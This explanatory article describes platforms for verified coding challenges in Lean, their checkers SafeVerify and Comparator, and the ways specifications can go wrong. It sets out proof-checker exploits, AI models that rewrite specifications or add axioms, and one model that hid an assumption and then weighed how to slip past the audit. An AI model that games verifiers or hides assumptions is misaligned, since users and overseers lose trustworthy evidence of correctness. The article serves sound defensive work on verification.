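# Specifications from untrusted contributors on platforms for verified coding challenges

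## How a platform for verified coding challenges works

A platform for verified coding challenges is a website where anyone can post a programming problem and anyone can submit a solution, much as on the practice site LeetCode. LeetCode runs each submitted program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. On a platform for verified challenges, the solver must submit a mathematical proof along with the program, showing that it gives a correct output for every input the problem allows, and software checks the proof.

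That only works if someone has first written a *specification*, a formal statement of which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are correct for them. A *challenge* combines a specification with a description in ordinary language and a function signature, which fixes the function's name and the types of its input and output. The *challenge author* is the person or AI system that writes the specification and posts the challenge, and the *solver* is the one that answers it. On an open platform, both may be strangers to the people who run the site.

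A pseudonymous independent researcher announced one such platform, Code with Proofs: the Arena, in November 2024. *A proposal for Safe and Hallucinatio-free coding AI* (GasStationManager, 2024) presented it as part of a plan for AI systems that prove their own code correct.

### One challenge from posting to acceptance

Suppose an author wants a function that sorts a list of integers. The description might read "given a list of integers, return the same integers in non-decreasing order". On the Arena the author writes the formal part in Lean, which is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, meaning software in which people write statements and proofs and which checks the proofs. As the developers put it in Lean (2026), a set of slides about the system, code and proofs share the same language. The formal part takes a few lines:

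```lean
def sortInts (xs : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem sortInts_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    (sortInts xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := sorry

theorem sortInts_perm (xs : List Int) :
    (sortInts xs).Perm xs := sorry
```

The word `def` introduces a function. Its input, `xs`, has type `List Int`, a list of integers, and the second `List Int` is the type of the output. The body follows `:=`. The word `theorem` introduces a statement that needs a proof, and because `xs` appears as an argument, each statement covers every list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element in the list is less than or equal to every later one; the dots mark where the two elements go. `Perm xs` means that the output is a permutation of `xs`, so it contains each integer as many times as `xs` does, in any order. `sorry` is a placeholder for code or a proof that nobody has written yet. Lean compiles a file that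 contains it but prints a warning.

The two theorems are *postconditions*, conditions that the output must satisfy. Together they allow exactly one correct output for each input, since the smallest integer must come first, the smallest of the rest second, and so on. If either theorem were missing, a program that does not sort could pass.

This challenge has no *precondition*, meaning an assumption about the input that the solver may rely on, but many others do. GasStationManager published a benchmark of 24 small problems alongside the Arena, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. One problem asks for the smallest factor of a number `a` other than 1, and its function takes a second argument, `h`, which is a proof that `a` exceeds 1. Callers must supply that proof, so the solver never has to deal with 0 or 1. The benchmark's problem on greatest common divisors has its precondition in the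 theorems instead. The function accepts every pair of natural numbers `x` and `y`, but both theorems assume `x > 0`, so they require nothing when `x = 0`. A function that returned 7 for the pair 0 and 5 would satisfy them, although the greatest common divisor is 5.

Postconditions, too, can be written in different places. For the longest common prefix of two lists, GasStationManager put the postcondition in the return type, so the function must return a list together with a proof that it is a prefix of both inputs and that no common prefix is longer.

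Back to sorting. A solver might submit an insertion sort:

```lean
def insertInt (x : Int) : List Int → List Int
  | []      => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: insertInt x ys

def sortInts (xs : List Int) : List Int := xs.foldr insertInt []
```

Here `[]` is the empty list and `y :: ys` is a list whose first element is `y` and whose remaining elements are `ys`. The helper function puts `x` in front of the first element that is at least as large. The main function starts from an empty list and uses `foldr` to insert the elements of `xs` one at a time.

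The solver then has to replace the two remaining placeholders with proofs. The natural route is to prove two facts about the helper, both by induction on the list. The first is that inserting `x` into `ys` gives a permutation of `x :: ys`, because the helper only moves `x` past other elements. The second is that inserting into an ordered list gives an ordered list. If `x ≤ y`, where `y` is the first element, then `x` is also at most everything after `y`, so it can go in front. Otherwise `y` stays in front, and it is at most everything behind it, because by the first fact those elements are just `x` and the old ones. Another induction, over the input list, extends both facts to `sortInts`.

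When the solver submits the file, Lean turns each proof into a fully explicit form and passes it to the *kernel*, the small core of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects it. Solvers usually build proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for the explicit steps. Tactics are large and sometimes have bugs, but an accidental bug does little harm because the kernel checks the resulting proof.

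The kernel checks proofs relative to a set of *axioms*, statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Lean's reference manual lists three that are standard for mathematics in Lean. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another makes related elements equal in a quotient, and the third picks an element from any type that has one. The placeholder `sorry` also rests on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The platform therefore has to check more than whether the file compiles. It has to confirm that the proofs use only permitted axioms and that the solver's theorems are still the ones the author published. Tools such as SafeVerify and Comparator do this. If both checks pass and the kernel accepts the proofs, the platform accepts the solution.

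### What an accepted proof establishes

For the sorting challenge, acceptance establishes that the solver's `sortInts` returns a permutation of the input in non-decreasing order for every finite list of integers. No set of tests could establish that, since there are infinitely many lists. The function also halts on every input, provided the platform bars definitions marked `partial`, which Lean exempts from its termination check. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, they are barred because an endless loop could otherwise meet the type requirement. These guarantees assume that Lean's logic is sound and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

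The specification does not limit running time, so it allows insertion sort, which can need n(n−1)/2 comparisons for a list of n elements, or about 500 billion for a list of a million. It also does not require solvers to do any work of their own. Another problem in the same benchmark asks for a function that keeps the elements of a list that satisfy a given test, and its specification states that the output equals `List.filter p xs`, a call to Lean's library function for that job. A solver can submit that call as the answer, and the proof is then trivial. In *Advent of Code program verification*, a discussion that Orendorff (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat forum, a user named suhr described this as a common difficulty with programming puzzles, saying that a proof is of little use when the specification and the code are nearly the same.

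The largest gap lies between the specification and the *intent*, meaning what a competent reader of the challenge's description would understand it to ask. For example, the slides in Lean describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem on the slide states that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, for any data, any compression level and any output limit at least as large as the data. This is a sensible thing to prove about a compression library, but it is also true of a pair of functions that copy their input unchanged, compressing nothing. The converted library also passed the test suite, so its users have other grounds for confidence, but a reader who saw only the theorem and the word "verified" could easily think the proof covers more than it does.

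Lean's reference manual, in its section on validating proofs, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can settle the first question, but it cannot determine whether the statement is the one somebody intended.

### Code with Proofs: the Arena

People exchanged challenges of this kind before the Arena. Proving for Fun hosts competitions for the proof assistant Isabelle. Codewars, a training site for programmers, added support for Lean in spring 2020. Leung (2020) thanked Lean users for the challenges they had already contributed and invited more of them to join.

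The Arena's more specific purpose was to produce training data. GasStationManager wanted AI models that write code with proofs, saw the lack of examples as a major obstacle, and thought a community-wide effort to create data might be necessary, at least for open-source models. The motive was safety. In the seminar talk *Towards Safe and Hallucination-Free Coding AIs*, GasStationManager argued that the easiest attack for a malicious superhuman AI would be to disguise harmful code as ordinary code, and that people could protect themselves by demanding a machine-checkable proof with any code an AI writes.

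Users post a challenge with a specification in Lean, other users submit code with proofs, and the site judges the submissions with Lean's proof checker. The first version checked for little more than the warning that `sorry` triggers. Within about two weeks of the launch, GasStationManager reported in *Progress Report #1* that users had contributed challenges and solutions to the demo site, and that some submissions had shown how to get around the check. Lean lets users extend its syntax, so a solver could redefine the word `theorem` so that it no longer required a proof. A solver could also add an axiom from which everything follows. Developers of Lean were among the people who pointed this out. GasStationManager admitted underestimating the problem and moved the checking into a separate tool, SafeVerify.

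Replying to the launch post, Shreyas Srinivas argued that the companies that train and sell AI models gain far more from crowdsourced data than the people who create it, and that contributors should settle on compensation before they start. GasStationManager answered that contributors could choose a non-commercial licence and that a separate system of bounties might develop. Xiyu Zhai, in another reply, questioned whether models would need so much data.

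The site's later history is only partly documented. Reservoir's *CodeProofTheArena* (2025), an entry in the index of Lean packages, lists a single release, dated 29 June 2025 and built on a pre-release of Lean 4.14. Lean has since passed version 4.35. Neither that entry nor GasStationManager's launch post and first progress report gives the number of challenges on the site, and the figure of 24 refers to the companion benchmark. In July 2025, GasStationManager's *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (2025) announced an app that can reuse the site's problems. The user writes a specification or takes one from the Arena, an AI agent produces code and a proof, and SafeVerify compares them with the specification. Reservoir's page for SafeVerify, in a version recent enough to cover AI solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, lists the Arena among the services that rely on the tool.

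Still, the Arena does not seem to have become widely known even among Lean users. In October 2025, Kirov (2025) asked the same chat forum, in *leetcode for lean*, whether anyone would like a site with a daily Lean problem. Others pointed to the old Codewars collection, and nobody mentioned the Arena. After trying a few of the Codewars problems, Kirov concluded that success would depend on curation, because too many candidate theorems are trivial or too hard. Lean's developers have since taken a more guarded approach with lean-eval, a public benchmark of hard mathematical statements. Anyone may propose a problem, but reviewers examine each one before adding it.

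### Whom each party has to trust

Four parties have a stake in a challenge: its author, the solver, the platform, and whoever later uses the accepted pairs of specification and code, for example to train a model.

How strictly a platform needs to check proofs depends on what it assumes about solvers. In Lean's reference manual, the developers call a proof attempt *honest* if its maker is trying to produce a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes or relies on tools with bugs. A *malicious* attempt is designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the system. The developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category, and these make up a good share of the submissions on a site that invites AI solvers. For malicious attempts, and specifically for proof marketplaces, they recommend the strictest of the manual's four levels of checking.

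The developers say that a result at any of those levels, from the tick marks in a code editor up to Comparator, is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to what people take it to mean. Comparator, the strictest level, also requires that someone write the challenge file in a trusted environment and that the operator trust or manually validate everything the file imports. Henrik Böving, who was developing Comparator, explained the design in a discussion that Rute (2025) had started, *FRO's new verifier*. The user trusts the challenge file and assumes the solution file "to be arbitrarily evil". On an open platform, strangers write the challenge files as well as the solutions, so the user can't assume that a challenge file is trustworthy.

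Authors are in the best position, because if they have written the right specification, they need to trust the platform's checker and the definitions in the libraries, but not the solver. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, runs a contest that works this way. Contestants modify Solidus, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, to make the compiled programs cheaper to run. An entry sets a record if it cuts the total cost by at least 0.1 percent and a single Lean theorem about the compiler's correctness can still be proved. Nobody reviews the entry for broken behaviour, because the theorem covers that, relative to a specification that contestants cannot change. Paradigm also tests that specification through a companion contest, in which people submit Ethereum programs and a test harness runs each one on both the real system and the formal model in Lean to detect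 any disagreement.

A solver has to trust the challenge's author. The specification decides what counts as correct, even if the description suggests otherwise, and it may be impossible to meet. In the discussion that Kirov started, Snir Broshi wished for a place to post unproved lemmas for others to prove, and conceded that some might be impossible because of a missing hypothesis. A solver could spend days finding that out. The solver also takes a security risk, because code in a Lean file can perform arbitrary actions while Lean compiles it. Anyone who builds a downloaded challenge on their own computer is running the author's code.

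The later users depend on all the others. In the same discussion of Lean's new checker, Jannis Limperg said that people who train models with reinforcement learning want to use it to reward an AI only for correct proofs. A checker can do this, and they can also rerun the kernel on every pair they download with modest computation. But if the specification doesn't match the description, the second run will accept the pair just as the first one did. Rute predicted that "a large number of times the challenge will have mistakes in it".

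## Checking a submitted proof against the published specification

Proof Market was a website where users offered bitcoin for proofs in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Its operator, Yoichi Hirai, offered 0.999 bitcoin of his own as a bug bounty for a proof of `False`, which should be unprovable. Hirai (2017), in *Blockchains*, showed the entry that won the bounty in January 2014. It declares a new type, also called `False`, gives it one element, and submits that element as the proof. Coq's kernel correctly accepted this because the new `False` is provable. The site never checked that the `False` in the answer was the one in the problem.

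Proof Market rejected submissions that contained certain words, including `Load`, `Declare` and `external`, but redefining `False` requires none of them. Hirai called the payment well deserved and wrote on the slide that he trusted bounties more than proof checkers. He posted a new bounty on `False` and closed the site the same year.

Lean users had the same difficulty. Shu (2020), in *Verifying proof of a particular theorem*, asked the Lean community's forum for an "unhackable" way to confirm that a file proves a given lemma, for instance to mark homework. Patrick Massot replied that people had discussed this for coding contests and had no bullet-proof method. Codewars kept a separate file that students could not edit. Four years later, the submissions that got past the Arena's first check by redefining `theorem` or adding an axiom compiled without errors. Successful compilation shows that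 a file is valid Lean, but not that it proves the intended statement, because the solver also wrote the parts of the file that determine what its terms mean.

Vadim Fomin was building TheoremMarketplace, which pays bounties for Lean proofs through a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Fomin (2024) told the forum in *blockchain theorem bounties* that his first checker pasted the theorem and the proof into one file, ran Lean on it, and looked for an error code or a `sorry`. Kim Morrison asked him to post a bounty for `False` so that people could start pointing out holes in the checker, and he did. Geoffrey Irving remarked that every existing bounty was already in effect a bounty for `False`, since anyone who proves `False` can prove every other theorem and collect all the bounties.

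The bounties were in play money. Mario Carneiro, who has written an independent checker for Lean, advised Fomin to keep them that way. He argued that "lean is not designed for security", that people offered money for a proof will first look for ways to cheat, and that a blockchain needs a simpler system such as Metamath. Bolton Bailey thought enough work could make Lean secure, but worried that users might rely on that work before it was finished. Eight days after his first post, Fomin replaced his checker with the Arena's new tool, SafeVerify. A year later, GasStationManager recalled that experts on the forum had broken both sites' first attempts.

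### The four levels in Lean's manual

Lean's reference manual ranks the available checks by strength. The weakest is a pair of blue tick marks that the editor shows beside a theorem. They mean that Lean could interpret the statement with the notation and definitions in force at that point, and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. The marks rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in tactics, but they do not cover the lemmas that the proof relies on. If a solver derives `sortInts_perm` from a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`, the ticks still appear beside `sortInts_perm`.

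The command `#print axioms` closes that gap by listing every axiom behind a theorem, including those that its lemmas use. It would report `sorryAx` for the unfinished lemma. It also lists any axioms that the solver added. An entry called `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on an unchecked result from compiled code. The listing is only as reliable as the session that prints it, so the manual still requires that all imported libraries come from honest authors. In the forum discussion of Lean's new checker, Rute mentioned an exploit that made the command report no axioms for a proof that used some.

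The third check looks for theorems that never went through the kernel. While Lean compiles a file, it keeps a record of accepted declarations. A *metaprogram*, which is code in the file that runs during compilation, can write to that record directly. Lean then saves the record in a compiled file with the extension `.olean`. The tool lean4checker reads the saved declarations and sends each one through the kernel. This catches planted theorems and faults in how Lean passes proofs to the kernel, but it assumes that the compiled file is well formed and that the build did not compromise the computer.

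It also cannot detect whether the symbols in a statement have their usual meaning. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example in which a solver redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, lean4checker and the axiom listing report no problem, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. This is the same trick as the one from Proof Market. To detect it, a checker needs a second copy of the statement that the solver has not touched.

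Comparator, the manual's highest level, compares the submitted theorem statement with the published one and isolates the solver's code while it compiles. Weaker combinations of checks are still in use. *Zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on 297 unsolved conjectures that treats compiler warnings as errors, bans 19 words and inspects the axiom listing. None of these measures checks that the submitted statement matches the published one.

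### SafeVerify

SafeVerify takes two compiled files. The *target* contains the author's definitions and theorems, with `sorry` wherever the solver must fill something in, and the *submission* contains the solver's version. According to Reservoir's page on the tool, SafeVerify first replays the contents of both files through the kernel, much as lean4checker does, and then uses only the replayed versions.

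It then goes through the target one declaration at a time. For each one, the submission must contain a declaration of the same name, kind and type. In Lean a theorem's type is its statement, so this step catches Rute's altered addition, where the two statements look alike on screen but refer to different operations internally. Definitions must also keep their bodies, unless they depend on `sorry`. Finally, nothing in the submission may use an axiom other than the three standard ones.

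The exception for definitions that depend on `sorry` is there so that the solver can fill in `sortInts`. It reaches further than an author might expect. Suppose the author of the sorting challenge had packed both postconditions into one definition:

```lean
def SortsCorrectly : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sortInts xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sortInts xs).Perm xs

theorem sortInts_correct : SortsCorrectly := sorry
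```

`SortsCorrectly` mentions `sortInts`, which is still unfinished, so it too depends on `sorry`. Under the rule on Reservoir's page, the solver may then replace the body of `SortsCorrectly`, for example with `True`, which makes the theorem trivial. The page's remedy is to have such a definition take the function as an argument. `SortsCorrectly f` would then apply to any function `f`, and the solver could not change the definition.

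SafeVerify leaves some tasks to the operator. It does not recheck imported files, and the submission must already have been compiled safely. It also cannot easily detect certain keywords that matter when the answer is supposed to be a program. One is `noncomputable`, which marks a definition that may use the axiom of choice, one of the three permitted axioms. A solver could prove that every list has an ordered permutation, use the axiom to define `sortInts xs` as such a permutation, and satisfy both theorems with a function that no computer can run. Another is `implemented_by`, which makes the compiler substitute a different function for the one the proofs are about. Reservoir's page suggests scanning the source text for such keywords and points to the Arena's judging script as an example.

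### Comparator

Lean's developers built Comparator to support the AIMO competitions, which test AI systems on mathematics. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the operator supplies a challenge file, a solution file and a short configuration. For the sorting challenge the configuration could read:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["sortInts_ordered", "sortInts_perm"],
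  "definition_names": ["sortInts"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator verifies only the theorems on the list. If the operator left out `sortInts_perm`, a function that always returns the empty list would pass. `definition_names` lists the definitions the solver may fill in, and everything else that the listed theorems mention must stay as the author wrote it, so the solver could not change `SortsCorrectly` here.

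1. Comparator compiles the challenge and then the solution, each in a sandbox. The code being compiled can read the whole file system, but it can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device files.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the definitions and proofs from each compiled file to a simpler format. Comparator avoids opening the compiled files itself because Lean follows the memory addresses in them blindly, so a crafted file could take over the process that reads it. Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, explained in the discussion with Rute that an attacker who took over the exporter could still only send data to Comparator, and could not make it print a false verdict.
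3. Comparator checks that every definition used in the listed theorems' statements, directly or through other definitions, is the same in both exports. This includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.
4. It checks the axioms behind the solver's proofs against the permitted list.
5. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the operator has enabled it, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

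The operator must not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox before checking the proof, because code in the solution could have altered the challenge file.

Comparator's first version could not have judged the sorting challenge, because, as Böving said in October 2025, it would reject a solution that filled in a definition on which a theorem depends. The list of permitted definitions was added later, and Reservoir's page includes a warning about it. In the page's example, a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. According to the page, a further verifier, possibly a human, must therefore always look at what the solver has filled in. This advice applies to every coding challenge, since every solution fills in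 a definition. A platform that accepts solutions automatically has to rely on the specification to exclude unwanted ones.

Böving measured about 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof, including a recheck of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. That is acceptable for a contest, but he guessed that training a model would need checks of a second or less. Jannis Limperg asked for a faster mode that skips the Mathlib recheck, since expensive processors would otherwise sit idle. Böving resisted because people would no longer know what a pass from the official tool meant. Rute feared that without a fast checker, developers would train models against weaker checks, and the models would learn to exploit those checks without anyone noticing.

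### Correct proofs that a checker may refuse

Comparator requires statements to match in their internal form. Two statements that Lean could show to be the same by unfolding definitions do not match if they are written differently. Even statements with identical text can fail to match. Eric Wieser pointed out in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025) that Lean generates auxiliary names while it processes a file, and that the same line can produce different internal terms in two files if those names differ. Rute considered such tools arguably too strict in these cases. It is unclear how often this happens.

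The more common cause of rejection in Patel's figures is a shortcut in the proof. He ran SafeVerify on AI-written solutions that compiled and contained no `sorry`. It accepted 203 of 234 from Claude Code with Opus 4.5, 90 of 92 from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, and 39 of 45 from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Most of the failures used `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and leaves no proof for the kernel to check. Some uses were harmless, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. But in another, the model answered a question from the Putnam mathematics competition by having the computer count every case. Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms, although Patel had told it not to.

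These refusals are mostly tolerable on an open platform because the solver can replace `native_decide` with an explicit proof, or start from a copy of the challenge file to keep the statement intact. A false acceptance is harder to correct because nobody has a reason to look at the solution again.

### Comparing specifications while a model trains

In Lean, the checker can query the kernel for the exact statement that a proof establishes. Other verification tools need a different kind of comparison. Dafny, a programming language, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, rely on an automatic prover for most of the proving and keep the specification, code and proof hints in one file. A solver who edits that file can also change the specification.

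Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained language models on files that contain the specification and had to stop the models from changing it. Their audit extracts the specification from each submission and compares it with the original, including the functions' signatures, preconditions and postconditions, the type declarations they mention, and the measures that show a program terminates. The audit compares the parsed content of each clause, so it allows edits that leave that content unchanged.

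| Edits that pass | Edits that fail |
| --- | --- |
| Reformatting; changing comments or white space | Weakening a postcondition |
| Renaming a local variable | Adding or strengthening a precondition |
| Reordering independent clauses | Dropping a clause or a termination measure |
| Adding an assertion inside a function's body | Narrowing the types in a signature |

The other half of the audit looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as unchecked assumptions and axioms. It ignores any that the problem's author included, so it relies on the author as much as Comparator does.

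Ma and colleagues set the rewards so that cheating never scores higher than an honest attempt. A complete proof of the intact specification gets between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial attempt gets between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification gets between −1 and 0. One that assumes what it should have proved gets at most −2, less than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

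At the start of training on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The rate fell to nearly zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters. On SWE-Proof, a set of problems drawn from real Python projects, the same model's rate ended at 0.4 percent. The fall is good evidence that the models stopped rewriting specifications, because the audit has the exact specification to compare against. It is weaker evidence that they stopped hiding assumptions, because the audit checks for those by searching for a fixed list of constructs and would miss any trick not on the list.

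In one episode, a model was working on a problem whose specification no program could meet. It worked this out and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. An audit caught the assumption. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

### Faults in the checkers

All these methods depend on the kernel, and in 2026 several people found ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of `False`. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post from that summer, says that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. A given bug matters to a platform only if it gets past that platform's particular checks.

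In January, James Hanson used a malformed number to get a false proof past SafeVerify (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). On the TheoremMarketplace thread, Rute recommended switching to Comparator together with independent kernels, and Fomin said he had already planned to replace SafeVerify. Hanson then found that a specially chosen name in the export format could pass for additional lines of data. The developers were already moving to JSON, which handles such names properly.

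The summer's kernel bugs fall into two groups in the Lean Language Reference. Some can be exploited only if the solver's code runs in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. Patrick Hulin found one of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* announced the fix. Others remain exploitable after the export, so they also affect Comparator. Ramana Kumar found one of these and used it in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check some arguments in a certain kind of type definition, and the Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* reported the fix.

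Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a discussion-site post in which a user named skybrian shared extracts from the developers' post-mortem, traces this to an unrelated bug that nanoda's maintainer had just fixed. Lean's developers pushed their own fix an hour after receiving the report. They concluded that a second kernel still helps if users keep both up to date, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because AI models had become strong enough to find the bug.

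The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* lists more repairs. They fixed a faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition, a cache that made some comparisons depend on earlier ones, memory corruption, and errors in old versions of an arithmetic library. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported the cache problem using the company's internal models. The Nanoda kernel rejected the false proofs that exploited the cache but accepted the one that exploited the faulty test, so two kernels can share a weakness. Lean's developers now run the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests independent checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid ones they accept.

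The security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, described a different kind of fault, in which Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different results for one operation on text. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction. The kernel was sound, and the axiom listing showed that the proof relied on compiled code. A checker that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the discrepancy within five days.

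A platform can limit the damage from such faults by checking each proof with two up-to-date kernels and by rechecking its accepted solutions after every kernel fix. Rechecking a thousand solutions at 20 seconds each would take less than six hours on one core.

### The file that Comparator trusts

These checks don't help if the challenge file is wrong. The manual lists the assumptions that remain after a Comparator check, and the last is that the challenge file contains no human error or misleading presentation. Lean Eval, a benchmark described on Reservoir, meets that condition by having trusted authors write the statements.

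TheoremMarketplace has an example of an honest mistake. Bailey offered a bounty for a proof that π is transcendental, but wrote that no polynomial takes the value 0 at π, which is false because the zero polynomial does. He noticed within moments and posted a corrected version. The original stayed on the blockchain, where no correct checker will accept a proof of it. Rute noted the opposite danger, that a mistake could make a problem trivial to prove. Someone could then claim the bounty with a trivial proof, even though the checker works perfectly.

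Rute wanted a tool that would take a long AI-written proof and extract a short, trusted challenge file, containing only the main theorems and the definitions they need, for a person to read. Böving called generating such files from an untrusted source "an easy trap for correctness". The extracted file would contain whatever definitions the AI chose, so a successful comparison would show only that the solution matches a file made from it. Rute later proposed that someone restate the theorem independently and then use the original solution to prove the new version.

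## How a specification can be wrong and still compile

When an author posts a challenge, Lean checks that the specification has valid syntax and that its types fit together, so a statement that treats a list as a number will not compile. But small changes to the sorting challenge produce specifications that still compile and no longer describe sorting.

### Faulty versions of the sorting challenge

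A specification is *weak* if it accepts outputs that the intent would reject. The simplest weak version of the sorting challenge leaves out the theorem about permutations, so that a solver can return `[]` for every input. An author who notices this might add that the output must have the same members as the input:

```lean
theorem sortInts_mem (xs : List Int) (a : Int) :
    a ∈ sortInts xs ↔ a ∈ xs := sorry
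```

A function that turns `[2, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]` still passes, because membership ignores repetition. If the author also requires equal lengths, the function can return `[1, 1, 2]`. Only a condition that counts each integer, as `Perm` does, rules out all of these.

Weak specifications mainly hurt the people who use the code. Someone who sorts a list of payments with the function that drops duplicates loses one of any two equal payments, even though the function has a valid proof. A benchmark that includes the challenge also counts the function as a success, although it doesn't sort correctly.

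AI models make the same kind of mistake. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well they write specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, includes a problem about pairs of numbers that share no factor other than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6.

An *unsatisfiable* specification is one that no program can meet. An author who reads "increasing order" strictly might write `<` where the sorting challenge has `≤`:

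```lean
theorem sortInts_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    (sortInts xs).Pairwise (· < ·) := sorry

theorem sortInts_perm (xs : List Int) :
    (sortInts xs).Perm xs := sorry
```

Suppose one theorem requires a function's output to be strictly increasing, and a second requires it to be a permutation of the input. No function can satisfy both for the input `[2, 2]`, because its only permutation is `[2, 2]` itself, and 2 is not less than 2. Either theorem alone is easy to satisfy, the first by always returning the empty list and the second by returning the input unchanged. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repositories, treats such inconsistent sets of theorems as a separate kind of error and warns that they can pass compilation and review by the benchmark's curators.

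Because of this error, a solver who writes a correct sorting function cannot win. If the challenge is part of a benchmark, every AI system fails it, and the failure looks like a lack of ability.

If the contributor writes `≥` by mistake, the challenge can be won, but only by a function that sorts in the opposite order to the one described. A solver who follows the description loses, and any winning solution gives the user a verified program that sorts the wrong way.

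A *vacuous* specification holds of every program. This can happen when an author tries to make a challenge easier. Say the author wants to spare solvers the empty list and lists with duplicates:

```lean
theorem sortInts_ordered (xs : List Int) (hne : xs ≠ [])
    (hd : ∀ a ∈ xs, ∀ b ∈ xs, a ≠ b) :
    (sortInts xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := sorry
```

The second precondition, `hd`, is meant to exclude duplicates. But `a` and `b` can both be the first element, and then `hd` requires that element to differ from itself. Only the empty list satisfies `hd`, and `hne` excludes the empty list. If the theorem about permutations has the same preconditions, the solver can submit any function and still prove it. The user gets a theorem that applies to no list, and a benchmark again counts a false success.

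The requirements in some specifications are correct but leave out something that matters to the user. The sorting challenge's specification, for example, sets no limit on running time. Feng, Kafle and colleagues point out in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) that existing Lean benchmarks for verified code omit such limits. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues checked running time outside the specification in *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 problems from LeetCode and the contest site Codeforces. They submitted the code for each problem to its original site, which enforces a time limit.

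Stability is another common omission. A stable sort keeps elements with equal keys in their original order. This doesn't matter for integers, since equal integers are identical, but it does for records. If the input is (2, Ann), (1, Bo), (2, Cy) and the program sorts by score, both Bo, Ann, Cy and Bo, Cy, Ann are ordered permutations. A user who has already sorted the records by name and expects each score group to stay alphabetical needs the first. The specification is weak if the description promises stability, but if the description doesn't mention ties, the author has made no error and the user has to notice the gap.

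### Errors of encoding

An author can have the right condition in mind and still get it wrong in Lean. Many of these slips involve the symbols for "and" (`∧`) and "if … then" (`→`). Here the author wants to require order only for non-empty lists:

```lean
theorem sortInts_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    xs ≠ [] ∧ (sortInts xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := sorry
```

The theorem uses `∧` where it needs `→`, so it requires every list to be non-empty. It is false for the empty list, so no implementation of `sortInts` can satisfy the challenge.

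Missing parentheses can have the opposite effect:

```lean
theorem sortInts_correct (xs : List Int) :
    (sortInts xs).Perm xs ∧ xs ≠ [] → (sortInts xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := sorry
```

The author meant to require that the output is a permutation of the input and that, if the input is non-empty, the output is in order. Lean groups `∧` before `→`, so the theorem requires order only if the output is a permutation and the input is non-empty. A function that reverses every list fails because its output is a permutation but not always in order. A function passes if its output is never a permutation of a non-empty input. For example, it could return the empty list for `[0, -1]` and `[-1, 0]`, and `[0, -1]` for every other input.

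Lean functions must also return a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave the result undefined. If `ys` is a list of integers, `ys[i]!` is the element at position `i`, counting from 0, or 0 if `i` is past the end. An author might define sorted order by requiring `ys[i]! ≤ ys[i+1]!` for every `i < ys.length`, which goes one position too far. For the output `[3, 5]`, the last comparison is 5 ≤ 0, so the specification rejects a correct answer. For `[-5, -3]`, the last comparison is −3 ≤ 0, which is true, so an author who tried only negative numbers would not notice the error.

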